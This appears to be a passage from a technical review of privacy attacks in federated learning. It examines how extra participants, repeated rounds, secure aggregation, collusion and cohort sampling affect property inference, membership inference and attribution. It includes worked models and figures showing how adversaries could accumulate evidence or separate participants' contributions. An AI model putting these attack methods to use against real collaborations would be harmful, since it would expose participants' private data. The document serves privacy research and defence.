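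Datasets would not shrink this way in most real collaborations, because a hospital that joins brings its own records and takes none from the others. An adversary could also collect auxiliary data elsewhere. The curves may therefore overstate how much protection extra participants give. In the experiment by Lam and colleagues, each participant had 32 photos however many participants there were. The AUC still fell quickly as participants were added, so shrinking datasets can't be the whole explanation.

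The fixed total also causes a problem with the Yelp authors, who had written about 1,600 reviews each on average. With 30 participants, an even split gives each participant 540 reviews, so the target and the adversary together could hold only 1,080. If nobody else had reviews by the author in question, some of that author's reviews must have been left out. Melis and colleagues don't explain how they handled this, or whether the target's data became more concentrated on one author as the number of participants grew.

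Adding participants also changes the joint model. With synchronised SGD, the server adds up the gradients, and Melis and colleagues kept the same learning rate. If everyone's gradients are similar, each step with 30 participants is about 15 times as large as with two. This changes the parameter values the model passes through during training, so its features may separate the property better or worse. Naseri and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the models, but the accuracy of their gender classifier still fell as participants joined. It fell only from 90% to 87% between 5 and 20 participants, while the AUC of the attack fell from 0.97 to 0.70. A worse joint model is therefore unlikely to explain most of the attack's decline, though it may have contributed at 25 and 30 participants.

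Attack accuracy can also vary widely by chance between training runs. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack by Melis and colleagues on a gender classifier trained four times on LFW, with the adversary seeing the gradient of only one layer at a time. For one layer, the detector was right 95%, 53%, 66% and almost 100% of the time in the four runs, where guessing would give 50%. The attack did better on the least revealing layer in the fourth run than on the most revealing layer in the second. Seeing all the layers at once may reduce this variation, but a difference of a few hundredths between two points on a curve means little if each comes from one run.

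The overall decline is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the number of participants made no difference and the six AUCs from Naseri and colleagues varied only at random, they would fall at every step once in 720 times. Naseri and colleagues also trained with two kinds of privacy noise, and those results stay within 0.04 of the undefended ones at every participant count.

### Easier and harder conditions for the adversary

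In all these experiments except the controls, the target was the only honest participant with the property. This helps the adversary, because nobody else's data can set off the detector. Lam and colleagues call this assumption limiting, since many participants may have data with the property in practice. How realistic the assumption is depends on the property. It may well be true that only one participant has photos of a particular person or reviews by a particular author. But if a dozen people each contributed a thousand photos, nearly all of them would have some with sunglasses. The LFW curves are for properties like this, which many participants would normally share, so the attack would probably do worse on them in a real collaboration.

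On the other hand, the AUC for synchronised SGD describes what the adversary can learn from a single round. For a property of the target's whole dataset, averaging over many rounds can raise the AUC a lot. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the property is present, and the errors in different rounds are independent. The AUC after averaging n rounds is then

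$$\mathrm{AUC}_n = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUC of only 0.6 in a single round would rise to about 0.99 after 100 rounds. Some errors recur from round to round, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a weak result for one round doesn't mean that the adversary learns little over the whole of training.

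The adversary could also attack actively. In a larger group, each active update should have less influence on the joint model because it is one of many, but the adversary can push the model in the same direction every round. Melis and colleagues tested this only with two participants. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that Wang and colleagues later developed an attack in which a participant poisons the training to infer whether and when a property appears. The curves for passive attacks can't show how many participants would be needed to stop this kind of attack.

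### Someone's data, but whose?

With two participants, any property the adversary finds must belong to the target, but with 12, a high score means only that the property is somewhere in the data of the 11 others. Melis and colleagues knew who the target was in their experiments because they had given that participant the data with the property. A real adversary would not know, and might not be able to tell whether one participant had all the examples or several had some.

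This makes the leak much less serious for common properties. Few people would be surprised that one of 11 participants has photos of people in sunglasses.

A face or an author's style still identifies a particular person, and Melis and colleagues argue that leaking it is a breach of privacy even if nobody can trace it to a participant. The adversary may also manage to trace it using outside information. In some collaborations the participants know one another's identities, and their social networks could reveal which of them knows the person in the photos. If the face first appears just after someone joins, as in the newcomer experiment, the timing suggests that the photos came from that participant.

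## Why does accuracy fall, and why do some properties stay visible?

Each new participant adds a gradient to the aggregate, but the adversary wants only the target's. On face photos, the attack got steadily worse as the other gradients accumulated, but some Yelp authors stayed recognisable among 30 participants. A simple model that treats the target's gradient as signal and the others as noise explains much of the decline on faces. It doesn't work for rare words, because most participants add no noise to them.

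### Signal and noise

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are calculated rather than measured in an experiment. Suppose the adversary's detector turns each round's aggregate into a single score. If the target's batch has the property, the score goes up by a fixed amount, which is the signal. Every honest participant, including the target, also adds noise by moving the score up or down at random, because its batch happens to contain darker photos or more smiles than usual. The adversary's own gradient adds no noise, since the adversary subtracts it.

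With K participants, K−1 honest ones add noise. Independent pushes partly cancel, so the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and four times as many honest participants make twice as much noise. The signal stays the same. Let d be the separation, meaning the distance between the average scores with and without the property, divided by the spread of the scores. Then

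$$d(K) = \frac{d(2)}{\sqrt{K-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two scores, each with its own noise.

The model has one unknown, so a single measurement determines all its values. Melis and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.8 with 12 participants on the LFW photos, which implies that d(12) is about 1.19 and d(2) about 3.95.

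| Participants (K) | Separation (d) | AUC from one round | Rounds to average for an AUC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 91 |

The model's AUC of 0.997 for two participants agrees with the measured 1.0. The model may also explain why the attack seemed to hold up until there were about a dozen participants. When the AUC is close to 1, even a large loss of separation lowers it only slightly. For example, going from two participants to four removes 42% of the separation but only lowers the AUC from 0.997 to 0.95.

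The AUCs that Naseri and colleagues measured fall more steeply than the model's. They measured 0.97 with five participants and 0.48 with 30, compared with 0.92 and 0.70 in the model. In their experiment, each participant's dataset shrank as more participants joined, which could explain much of the difference. Chance differences between photos cancel less in a smaller dataset, so each update also became noisier.

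If the noise in each update grows as √K for this reason, the separation falls roughly as 1/K instead of 1/√K. When this version is set to match the measured 0.76 at 15 participants, it gives 0.99 at five, 0.86 at 10 and 0.70 at 20, all within 0.02 of the measurements. Its values of 0.66 at 25 participants and 0.64 at 30 are too high, since the real attack was hardly better than guessing. A poorly trained detector and a less accurate joint model may explain the remaining drop. Datasets wouldn't shrink like this in most real collaborations, so the slower decline in the table is probably a better guide to them.

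*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) also treats the other participants' updates as noise. It proves that the sum of many independent updates approaches a normal distribution, provided that single updates don't grow too large as participants join. This supports the choice of Φ. But the adversary in the paper is a server that must tell which of two known updates a participant sent, and it uses every entry of the aggregate instead of one score. If the entries vary independently, each adds some evidence, and the separation grows with the square root of the number of entries.

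In one example from Ngo and colleagues, 20 other participants send updates whose entries are spread evenly between −½ and ½. By their formula, the two most different updates have a separation of 2.4 if an update has 10 entries and 4.9 if it has 40, which correspond to AUCs of 0.96 and 0.9997. Real models have thousands or millions of entries, though these are far from independent. They also ran the attack on models trained with model averaging, one on census records and one on handwritten digits, and found that the server could keep both false alarms and misses low after a single round.

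Inferring a property is harder because the adversary doesn't know the candidate updates and has to learn from examples how the property changes a gradient. The decline on LFW therefore shows how well one kind of detector worked despite the noise, and a better detector would shift the whole curve. A detector that doubled the separation would keep the AUC at 0.8 or above up to 45 participants.

### Adding up the evidence from many rounds

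The AUCs in the table are for one round. If the target's data keep the property across rounds, averaging the scores from R independent rounds multiplies d by √R. To hold the AUC at 0.8, the adversary needs (K−1)/11 rounds, which is about 3 with 30 participants and 91 with 1,000. Melis and colleagues trained several of their models for 3,000 rounds, so 91 rounds would be a small part of training.

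Extra participants may therefore only delay the discovery of a lasting property. They protect much better against inferences about a single moment, such as whether a face was in yesterday's batch, because the adversary can observe that moment only once.

Some experiments support the idea that evidence accumulates. When Melis and colleagues inferred the gender of student reviewers, the attack improved as the adversary collected more updates, although there were only two participants and the detector also had more examples to learn from. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) tried to identify which of 50 participants had a certain record, using only aggregates. Ten participants took part in each of 300 rounds. They compared methods that combine rounds to separate the participants' contributions, and these generally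 became more accurate with more rounds.

The same thing happens with published statistics. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024), which studies aggregate location data, notes that the risk to each person rises with the number of observations. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the privacy loss from each release.

Some rounds give the adversary much less information than others, although the √R rule assumes that all are equally informative. Kerkouche and colleagues found that updates with and without the record were easy to tell apart early in training but became more alike later, when gradients are smaller and one record has less effect. Giving every round the same weight can then make the attack less accurate. In one test, a method that averaged its per-round decisions equally reached an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of true cases found)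 of 0.83 by round 20 and then dropped quickly. A method that accounted for each round's reliability peaked at 0.79 in round 120 but was more stable. A property shared by many photos may fade less than a single record does, but nobody has measured this for the attack by Melis and colleagues.

The rule also assumes that the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next. This fails if another participant's data always look a little like the property. For example, the adversary may be looking for sunglasses while that participant's friends wear heavy dark-rimmed glasses. If the noise in any two rounds has a correlation of 0.01, the adversary needs about 980 rounds instead of 91 to reach an AUC of 0.8 with 1,000 participants. At a correlation of 0.05, the AUC stays below 0.66 however long the training lasts. With 30 participants, three rounds are still enough to reach 0.8 at either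 correlation.

Noise can also be correlated between participants in the same round, for instance if they all add holiday photos in August. It then cancels less when their updates are combined. With 30 participants, a correlation of 0.05 between each pair lowers the single-round AUC from 0.70 to 0.63.

The attack is also harder when the target's data change between rounds. If the face is in only a tenth of the target's batches and the adversary doesn't know which ones, the average signal is a tenth as large and the adversary needs a hundred times as many rounds, or about 260 with 30 participants and 9,000 with 1,000. Having many participants therefore hides someone who appears in one weekend's photos much better than someone who appears in nearly all of them.

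### Why rare words are hard to hide

Under the model's assumptions, every honest participant adds noise in every round. But in the embedding layer of a text model, most participants add nothing to most rows, because the gradient for an unused word is zero. Other participants obscure a word's row only if they use the word too, so if only the target uses it, the row in the aggregate is the same with 30 participants as with two.

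With 30 participants there are 28 besides the adversary and the target. If each of them has a probability p of using the word in a given round, and they choose their words independently, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-p)^{28}$$

For a word with p = 0.001, this probability is 97%, so the target's use of it is almost always exposed. It is 75% for p = 0.01 and only 5% for p = 0.1. Rare words can therefore stay detectable among many more participants than common words. Even with 1,000 participants, in 37% of rounds none of the other 998 would use the word with p = 0.001.

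A combination of fairly rare words can make an author stand out, even if none of the words is unique to that author. Take five words with p = 0.01 each. Among 28 other participants, any one of them turns up by chance in about a quarter of rounds, but all five turn up together in only about one round in 1,000. The true rate would be higher, because words on the same topic tend to occur together. With 1,000 participants, all five words would turn up in nearly every round, so the combination would no longer help the adversary detect the author.

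Melis and colleagues suggest that unusual combinations of words kept some Yelp authors recognisable, which these calculations show is possible. But they didn't test this, for example by removing an author's favourite words. Their joint model used only the 3,000 most frequent words in the reviews, so it would seldom have included a word with p = 0.001. A word that one of the ten authors used constantly could still have been frequent overall and rare among the other participants.

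Better evidence comes from the way their membership inference attack on the Yelp health reviews lost precision as the target's batches grew:

| Reviews in the batch | Precision | Honest participants with 32 reviews each that would supply as many reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92% | 1 |
| 64 | 84% | 2 |
| 128 | 75% | 4 |
| 256 | 66% | 8 |
| 512 | 62% | 16 |

Melis and colleagues ran this test with only two participants. But a larger batch affects the list of words in the same way as more participants would, since 16 batches of 32 reviews produce the same list as one batch of 512 if the reviews come from the same source. The precision at different batch sizes therefore gives an idea of how quickly other people's words would hide the target's. If half the reviews they tested were in the data (they don't give the proportion), a precision of 92% means the attack wrongly flagged about 9% of the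 reviews that weren't, and 62% means it wrongly flagged about 61%.

On location check-ins, precision fell more slowly and was still 91% with batches of 500. This fits the idea that rarity matters, because the model distinguished 30,000 places but only 5,000 words, and a list of ten or more places one person has visited is hard to match by chance.

Unlike averaging, this attack doesn't automatically improve with more rounds. Under Melis and colleagues' rule, a review counts as a member if it matches even one batch during training. If a review that isn't in the data passes this test by chance in one batch out of 1,000, it has a 95% chance of passing at least once over 3,000 rounds. An adversary who watches for longer under this rule therefore gets more false alarms, and would do better to count how often a review passes.

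Larger batches also protect only some kinds of properties. They make it harder to spot one review among many. But if every photo in a batch shows sunglasses, a larger batch should make the property easier to detect, because the differences between the photos average out and the sunglasses remain.

### A limit on the leak per round

The signal-and-noise model covers one detector. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes a more general approach. It puts an upper limit on how much information the aggregate can carry about one participant, whatever method the adversary uses. The limit is on mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The answer to a yes/no question is worth one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

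In their setting, the adversary is a server that sees only the aggregate because of secure aggregation. They prove that for synchronised SGD, the information that one round's aggregate carries about a participant's update is at most

$$\frac{c\,m}{(N-1)\,B} + \frac{m}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

Here B is the batch size, m is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and c is a constant that depends on the shape of the gradients' distribution. N is the number of participants whose updates the server can't see individually. Both terms shrink roughly as 1/N. The limit for a whole training run is the limit for one round multiplied by the number of rounds.

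Unlike K, N excludes the adversary. An adversarial participant who subtracts its own update is left with the sum of the other K−1 updates, so N = 20 corresponds to K = 21. A server that colludes with some participants can likewise subtract their updates, so only the remaining ones count towards N.

The second term comes from the variance of the summed updates. If every update follows a normal distribution with the same variance, the sum of all N updates has N units of variance, and N−1 of them come from other participants. Half the logarithm of N/(N−1) is the information the sum gives about the target's update in one direction. In base 2, this is 0.5 bits for N = 2, about 0.037 bits for N = 20 and 0.015 bits for N = 50. The first term corrects for gradients that aren't exactly normal.

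This agrees with the signal-and-noise model, in which the separation d is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of honest participants. When a signal is weak, the information it carries is proportional to d², so it is inversely proportional to the number of honest participants. Because d² grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the information does too.

However, the limit is too loose to rule out property inference. It grows with m, and a large network's gradients can vary in many directions. An adversary needs at most one bit to learn whether a certain person is in the photos. With m = 1,000, the second term alone allows 37 bits per round for N = 20, and it falls below one bit only when N reaches about 720.

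Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 participants, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos of objects and animals). They trained a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between a participant's update and the aggregate. The leakage fell with more participants. Under synchronised SGD with more than 20 participants, it dropped below 2% of the information in a batch on MNIST and below 5% on CIFAR-10. By their estimates, a batch of 32 images contains about 18,000 bits on MNIST and 45,000 on CIFAR-10, so the leakage could still be as high as 360 bits on MNIST and 2,200 on CIFAR-10.

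Under model averaging, the leakage was below 0.1%, but mainly because it was divided by the information in the participant's whole dataset. In bits, it was comparable to the leakage under synchronised SGD. It also increased when participants made more passes through their own data before sending an update. This may help explain why Naseri and colleagues, whose participants made ten passes, got such high AUCs with model averaging.

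Their result for batch size needs a similar correction. With more than 20 participants, increasing the batch size from 16 to 256 cut leakage under synchronised SGD from around 4% to under 1% on MNIST and from around 12% to under 1% on CIFAR-10. But a batch of 256 images contains 16 times as much information as a batch of 16, so the percentages would have fallen to about 0.25% and 0.75% even if the number of leaked bits had stayed the same. The batch-size results for model averaging are more convincing because leakage more than halved while the dataset stayed the same size.

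Total leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as the theorem allows. A training method that leaks less per round can therefore leak more in total if it needs more rounds. By the time each method reached 85% accuracy on MNIST, synchronised SGD had leaked 0.11% of a participant's dataset and model averaging 0.058%, although synchronised SGD leaked less per round.

In another experiment, Elkordy and colleagues tested up to 1,000 participants, adding so little noise that the joint model stayed over 90% accurate. Leakage fell from 0.234% with two participants to 0.046% with 1,000. This is a fivefold reduction, but at the theorem's rate it would have been several hundredfold. The result is a reason not to extrapolate the 1/N decline from 50 participants to thousands, although the estimates may be unreliable for very small leakages. It is consistent with the theorem, which sets only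 an upper limit and leaves its constant open.

### Average leakage and the worst case

The proof requires all participants to draw their data independently from the same distribution. This assumption does not fit the experiments on property inference, where only the target and the adversary had data with the property. Elkordy and colleagues also tested participants with different data, including handwritten characters where each participant had a different person's handwriting, and the leakage still fell as participants joined. These tests do not establish whether it falls as fast for a single participant who differs from all the others.

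The proof also assumes that gradients have a convenient distribution. Elkordy and colleagues support this with research that requires a smooth loss function, which excludes networks with common components such as ReLU and max-pooling. The face classifiers of Melis and colleagues used both. For such networks, the evidence for the decline comes from measurements rather than the theorem.

A more basic objection is that mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when one person's data is badly exposed. If one possible dataset in 1,000 gave away ten bits and the others gave away nothing, the average would be 0.01 bits. Ngo and colleagues make this criticism, and add that nobody can compute the limit in practice because its constants are unknown. They also note that independent updates are the best case for privacy. If the other participants' updates depend on the target's update,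 the sum reveals more about the target's update.

Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), three of the five researchers behind the theorem, studied the worst case in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*. They asked when the other participants' updates could replace the noise that differential privacy normally requires. In their example with four participants, the last quarter of the entries is zero in three participants' updates but not in the fourth's, so anyone who sees the aggregate can read that quarter of the fourth update exactly. No finite guarantee of differential privacy is possible in this case, even if more participants with zeros in the same places are added.

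The example comes from the 2022 paper, where Elkordy and colleagues argued that participants' updates very rarely have zeros in the same places like this in practice. Their experiments used only images, though. In the embedding layer of a text model, it happens all the time, because everyone who doesn't use a rare word sends an update with zeros in that word's row.

Image models are also vulnerable in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues prove that the other updates can hide a change to one record only if the new record's gradient is a combination of gradients already in the round. Otherwise, the change moves the aggregate in a direction that nobody else's data could have produced. They conclude that large neural networks will almost never meet the conditions for a guarantee, because they usually have far more parameters than the participants have records.

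## When does adding participants give no protection?

Extra participants weaken the attack only if their updates are summed with the target's before the adversary sees them. The target's protection depends on the number of honest updates in that sum, not the size of the federation. A server that sees each update separately can learn as much about one participant in a federation of a million as in a federation of two. A large federation may also protect its members poorly if few of them take part at once. If a round includes ten phones out of a million, at most nine other updates hide the target's.

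### Who sees what

The table lists what different adversaries can get from a single round, assuming that everyone follows the protocol.

| Adversary | What it sees | Honest updates in the sum, including the target's | Does it know whose data has the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of K participants | The aggregate minus its own update | K − 1 | Only if K = 2 |
| c colluding participants out of K | The aggregate minus their own updates | K − c | Only if one honest participant is left |
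| Server without secure aggregation | Every update separately | 1 | Yes |
| Server with secure aggregation | The sum for a group of n participants | n | No, but it may find out over many rounds |
| The same server, colluding with c of the n | The group's sum minus their updates | n − c | Only if one honest participant is left |
| Next party in a sequence | The model just after the target trained it | No sum | Yes, if it knows the order |

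When participants collude, only the honest ones still add noise. If seven others in a group of 12 share their updates with the adversary, four honest participants remain, including the target, and the single-round AUC in the signal-and-noise model rises from 0.80 to 0.92. If ten share theirs, nothing hides the target's update. An organisation that signs up several times has the same advantage without accomplices. A hospital chain that enters its ten hospitals as ten participants gives the others no more protection from the chain than if it had joined once.

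Secure aggregation puts a server that follows the rules in much the same position as a fellow participant, since both see only sums. But a sum may cover fewer participants than the round does. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system in which the protocol's overhead limits each run to hundreds of users. The system therefore divides a larger round into groups, runs the protocol within each group, and adds the groups' totals outside the protocol.

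If 10,000 phones took part in groups of 200, the server could see 50 separate totals, and only 199 other updates would hide the target's. In the signal-and-noise model, the server would need about 18 rounds to reach an AUC of 0.8, compared with about 900 if it saw only the grand total. Both figures assume that the target takes part in every round.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a dishonest server can defeat secure aggregation however many users take part. The usual reply is that the server risks getting caught. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that such manipulation leaves anomalies that participants can detect, and Kerkouche and colleagues add that cryptographic checks can prevent it without making the model less accurate. But Pasquini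 and colleagues point out that verifying the sum of the updates is pointless if the server alone then computes the new model from it.

### Servers that read single updates

Adding participants gives no protection when the server can inspect each participant's update separately, because the other updates don't obscure it. For example, *FedMeNF* tests whether a server can tell what type of car each participant owns. The classifier's input is an image rendered by one participant's model, so the number of other participants doesn't affect it.

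A server can identify who sent an update even after the sender's name is removed, as Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*. They divided motion-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities among ten participants. The server recorded updates with known senders for eight rounds and trained classifiers on them. In the next 12 rounds, the classifiers identified the sender with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

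This experiment tests whether an attacker can identify a participant rather than infer a property. It may also be weak evidence about recognising individual people, because Akarma and colleagues pooled the recordings and gave each participant a different mix of activities, which the classifiers could have learned instead. Still, a stable mix of activities is enough to link a participant's updates to one another.

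Akarma and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to about 13% when participants scaled down any update above a maximum length. This drop is hard to explain, since the attack starts by normalising update lengths. The cap also changes how the joint model develops, which may partly explain the drop, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*IntraShuffler* reports a similar weakness in a system that shuffles updates to hide their senders and also has participants add noise. The attacker could still link updates from the same participant across rounds, because each participant's data leave a recurring pattern. Participants who added less noise were easier to link. The attacker only had to match updates within a limited window of rounds, which is easier than matching them over a whole training run.

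In property inference, linking lets the adversary average the scores of all the updates from one unknown participant. The adversary then needs to identify that participant only once.

### When parties pass the model along

In sequential training, each party trains the model on its own data and passes it to the next, and the model may go round the group several times. The parties never aggregate their updates, so each one receives a model just trained on the previous party's data.

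In *Information Leaks in Federated Learning*, Pustozerova and Mayer (2020) divided 10,000 shoppers' purchase records equally among 3, 10 or 15 parties, who took turns training a model to sort customers into groups. After each party's turn, the adversary tried to infer whether given records were in the first party's data. The attack generally worked best right after the first party had trained the model, and became less accurate as the others took their turns.

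Adding parties didn't lower the attack's peak accuracy. With 50 customer groups and 200 passes through the data per turn, the attack was around 80% accurate with three parties and 87% accurate with 15. Guessing would be 50% accurate, and the same attack on a model trained on all the data in one place was 73% accurate. Pustozerova and Mayer attribute the increase to overfitting, since each party had 3,333 records when there were three parties but only 666 when there were 15.

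This explanation applies to membership inference, which benefits from overfitting. Melis and colleagues showed that property inference worked on a model that wasn't overfitted, so there is less reason to expect it to improve with smaller datasets. Protection against property inference should still come from the parties who train between the target and the adversary, because their updates cover the target's. If the adversary is next in line after the target, there are no such parties.

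Two colluding parties can do even better if one comes just before the target and the other just after. The difference between the model the first passes on and the model the second receives is exactly the target's update, whether the group has three parties or 300. Pustozerova and Mayer suggest randomizing the order in each cycle, so that a party no longer knows whose turn came before its own.

Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, tested property inference in this setting. The second party tried to infer the share of women in the census records the first party had used. It trained thousands of stand-in models on samples with known shares of women, then trained a classifier to estimate the share from a model's parameters.

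| Data available to the second party | Up to half women, or more? | Which quarter of the range? |
|---|---|---|
| Half women, close to the first party's 53% men-and-women balance | 83–87% correct | 48–64% correct |
| 70% women, when the first party's pool had 41% | 68–86% correct | 42–55% correct |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

In the first row, women made up 50% of the records available to the second party and 53% of those available to the first. The ranges cover five ways of training the classifier. The attack was fairly sensitive to how closely the second party's stand-ins resembled the real model. With the 70% pool, training the stand-ins for ten passes instead of one reduced the accuracy on the simpler question to between 51% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. Only one party had trained the model before the adversary received it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the trace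 would remain after other parties trained the model further.

### Linking a property to a participant

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two aims of secure aggregation. One is to combine many updates so that the details of each become harder to discern, and the other is to hide which participant any remaining details came from. Secure aggregation can hide the source of details even when it fails to obscure the details themselves.

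Attribution means linking a property to a participant. It matters most when the participant's data are about one person, as with the phone in Domingo-Ferrer's example.

If the same participants take part in every round, the adversary can't tell from the aggregates alone which participant's data has the property. More rounds can make the adversary more confident that the property is present, but each round's aggregate is only a noisy version of the same total. If one of 12 participating hospitals is the adversary, its chance of naming the right hospital stays at one in 11 without other information.

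An absence can help identify which participant has the property. If one hospital's computers are down for 50 rounds and the detector's scores drop only during those rounds, that hospital becomes the obvious suspect. The newcomer in the experiment by Melis and colleagues could be identified in a similar way, because the scores changed when it joined.

In large federations, absences are the normal state of affairs, because the server calls on a different cohort in each round. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) gives an example with three participants, of whom two take part at a time. Suppose that each participant contributes the same number whenever it takes part, and that the server sees these totals:

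- Round 1, participants A and B: 5
- Round 2, participants B and C: 7
- Round 3, participants A and C: 6

Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives 4, which is twice A's number. So A contributed 2, B contributed 3 and C contributed 4, although the server never saw any of these numbers. If all three had taken part every time, the total would have been 9 in every round and the server could not have separated the three contributions.

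In general, each round gives the server one equation:

$$s_r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{r,i}\,x_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $s_r$ is the total in round r, $x_i$ is participant i's average contribution, and $A_{r,i}$ is 1 if that participant took part and 0 if not. The noise is the variation in contributions from round to round. N counts all the participants because the adversary is the server. With N unknowns, the server needs at least N rounds with suitably different cohorts, and more rounds to average out the noise.

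The server also needs to know who took part in each round, which it normally does because it chooses the cohort. A participant attacking the others has less information, since it misses the rounds it isn't selected for and may never learn who else was in a cohort.

Lam and colleagues separated whole updates in this way. Pasquini and colleagues object that the method requires the server to send out the same model in every round and the participants to keep using the same data. They add that it can't work in very large deployments, where most users take part only once. Such a user's update appears in only one equation, so other rounds can't help isolate it.

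### Separating scores instead of updates

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz found a way to do this during ordinary training, using a server that only observes. In their experiments, each of 50 participants took part in about 60 of the 300 rounds. The server had a record of which participants took part in each round. It also had a tenth of the training images in each dataset as auxiliary data, which it used to train a new detector for every round.

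The detector is a logistic regression, so its score is a weighted sum of the update's entries. This score is linear, so the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of their scores. Suppose an update has two entries, with weights 2 and −1. One participant sends (3, 1), which scores 5, and another sends (1, 4), which scores −2. The server can access only the sum, (4, 5), which scores 3, the total of the two participants' scores.

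The server can therefore score each aggregate first and then separate the scores. The older approach, based on the work of Lam and colleagues, separates the updates first and then scores them. For the network that Kerkouche and colleagues used on small colour photos, which had about 62,000 parameters, separating whole updates for 50 participants means estimating about 3.1 million numbers, whereas separating scores means estimating 50. Kerkouche and colleagues argue that small errors in the entries of the separated updates can add up when the detector combines them.

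Having fewer unknowns can't fully explain the difference, though. If the detector had the same weights in every round and the server solved the equations by ordinary least squares (the standard way to fit noisy equations), both orders would give identical scores, because every step is linear. The scores differ because the detector changes between rounds. When the server scores first, it applies each round's detector to that round's aggregate. When it separates first, it gets one average update per participant and applies every round's detector to that same average, whether the detector is from round 10 or round 200.

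The full method, PROLIN, also gives more weight to rounds in which the detector is reliable and keeps the estimated scores from taking extreme values when there are few rounds. It then looks for the assignment of the property to participants that best fits all the totals, given how scores are distributed with and without the property in the auxiliary data.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested whether the server could find participants who had a certain record, and whether it could find saboteurs. The saboteurs either reversed the signs of their updates or trained the model to make more mistakes. In each test, five of the 50 participants were targets. The server would get an F1 score of 0.8 if it named five participants and four were targets, and 0.18 if it named all 50.

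PROLIN's lowest F1 score in the tests with 50 participants was 0.69, against 0.56 for the older approach. But in one test on saboteurs who trained the model to make mistakes, the older approach found all five with no false alarms, while PROLIN's F1 score was 0.76. PROLIN usually got good results sooner, after roughly 2N rounds for N participants. With 50 participants, that was 100 rounds, and each participant took part in about 20 of them.

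### More participants, more unknowns

Kerkouche and colleagues also increased the number of participants from 50 to 200, keeping five to find. These are the F1 scores for detecting saboteurs who trained the model to make mistakes:

| Method | 50 participants | 100 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the updates, then score them | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Score the aggregates, then separate by ordinary least squares | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

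PROLIN's score also fell, but by less. The method in the second row declined almost as steeply as the older one, which suggests that scoring first did little by itself to keep attribution from getting worse as the number of participants grew. The weighting of rounds and the limits on extreme scores probably matter more.

The size of the federation matters for attribution because each new participant adds an unknown. If the server keeps the number of rounds fixed, it has fewer equations per unknown. At 2N rounds, 200 participants would require 400 rounds, but the main experiments ran for 300. If a fifth of the participants still took part in each round, the cohorts also grew from 10 to 40, which made every total noisier.

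Part of the fall comes from the F1 score itself, because five participants are harder to pick out of 200 than out of 50. Naming everyone would give an F1 of 0.18 with 50 participants but only 0.05 with 200. Even the older approach's 0.21 is therefore well above what a server could achieve without any information. A longer training run might restore much of the lost accuracy, as long as the participants' data stay the same.

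None of these tests covers a property like those Melis and colleagues inferred, such as whose face appears in the photos. Kerkouche and colleagues write that PROLIN can separate the scores of any linear detector, and there is some reason to expect it to work for such properties. One record has less influence on an update as the dataset grows, and their membership results got worse with larger datasets. A face that appears in most of a participant's photos wouldn't lose influence in this way.

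Other differences would make the task harder. Kerkouche and colleagues assigned images to participants at random, so everyone's data were alike apart from the record in question. Real participants differ in lasting ways, and an attacker who separates the scores could confidently accuse someone whose data always look a little like data with the property. A linear detector might also miss properties that a nonlinear one such as a random forest finds, and Melis and colleagues got their best results from a random forest.

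### What mixing leaves in the result

Secure aggregation hides participants' messages, but everyone still receives the result. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured leakage from both the messages and the result in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*. Their method lets hospitals find patterns of gene activity that vary between patients, without sharing data from individual cells. Each hospital sends a summary of the patterns in its own data, and a coordinator merges the summaries.

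Faes and colleagues tested membership inference on data from 261 people with and without lupus. People whose data went into a summary tend to fit its patterns slightly better than others do. An adversary who had someone's gene-activity profile and saw individual hospitals' summaries could infer membership with an AUC of 0.906. The AUC was 0.609 when the adversary saw only the merged summary. Faes and colleagues used this second case to model secure aggregation and did not run the cryptographic protocol.

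Secure aggregation helped small hospitals most. Without it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.61 for sites with 130 people to 0.98 for sites with 20. Dividing the same patients among more hospitals makes each hospital's summary more revealing, and only merging the summaries before anyone sees them removes the extra risk.

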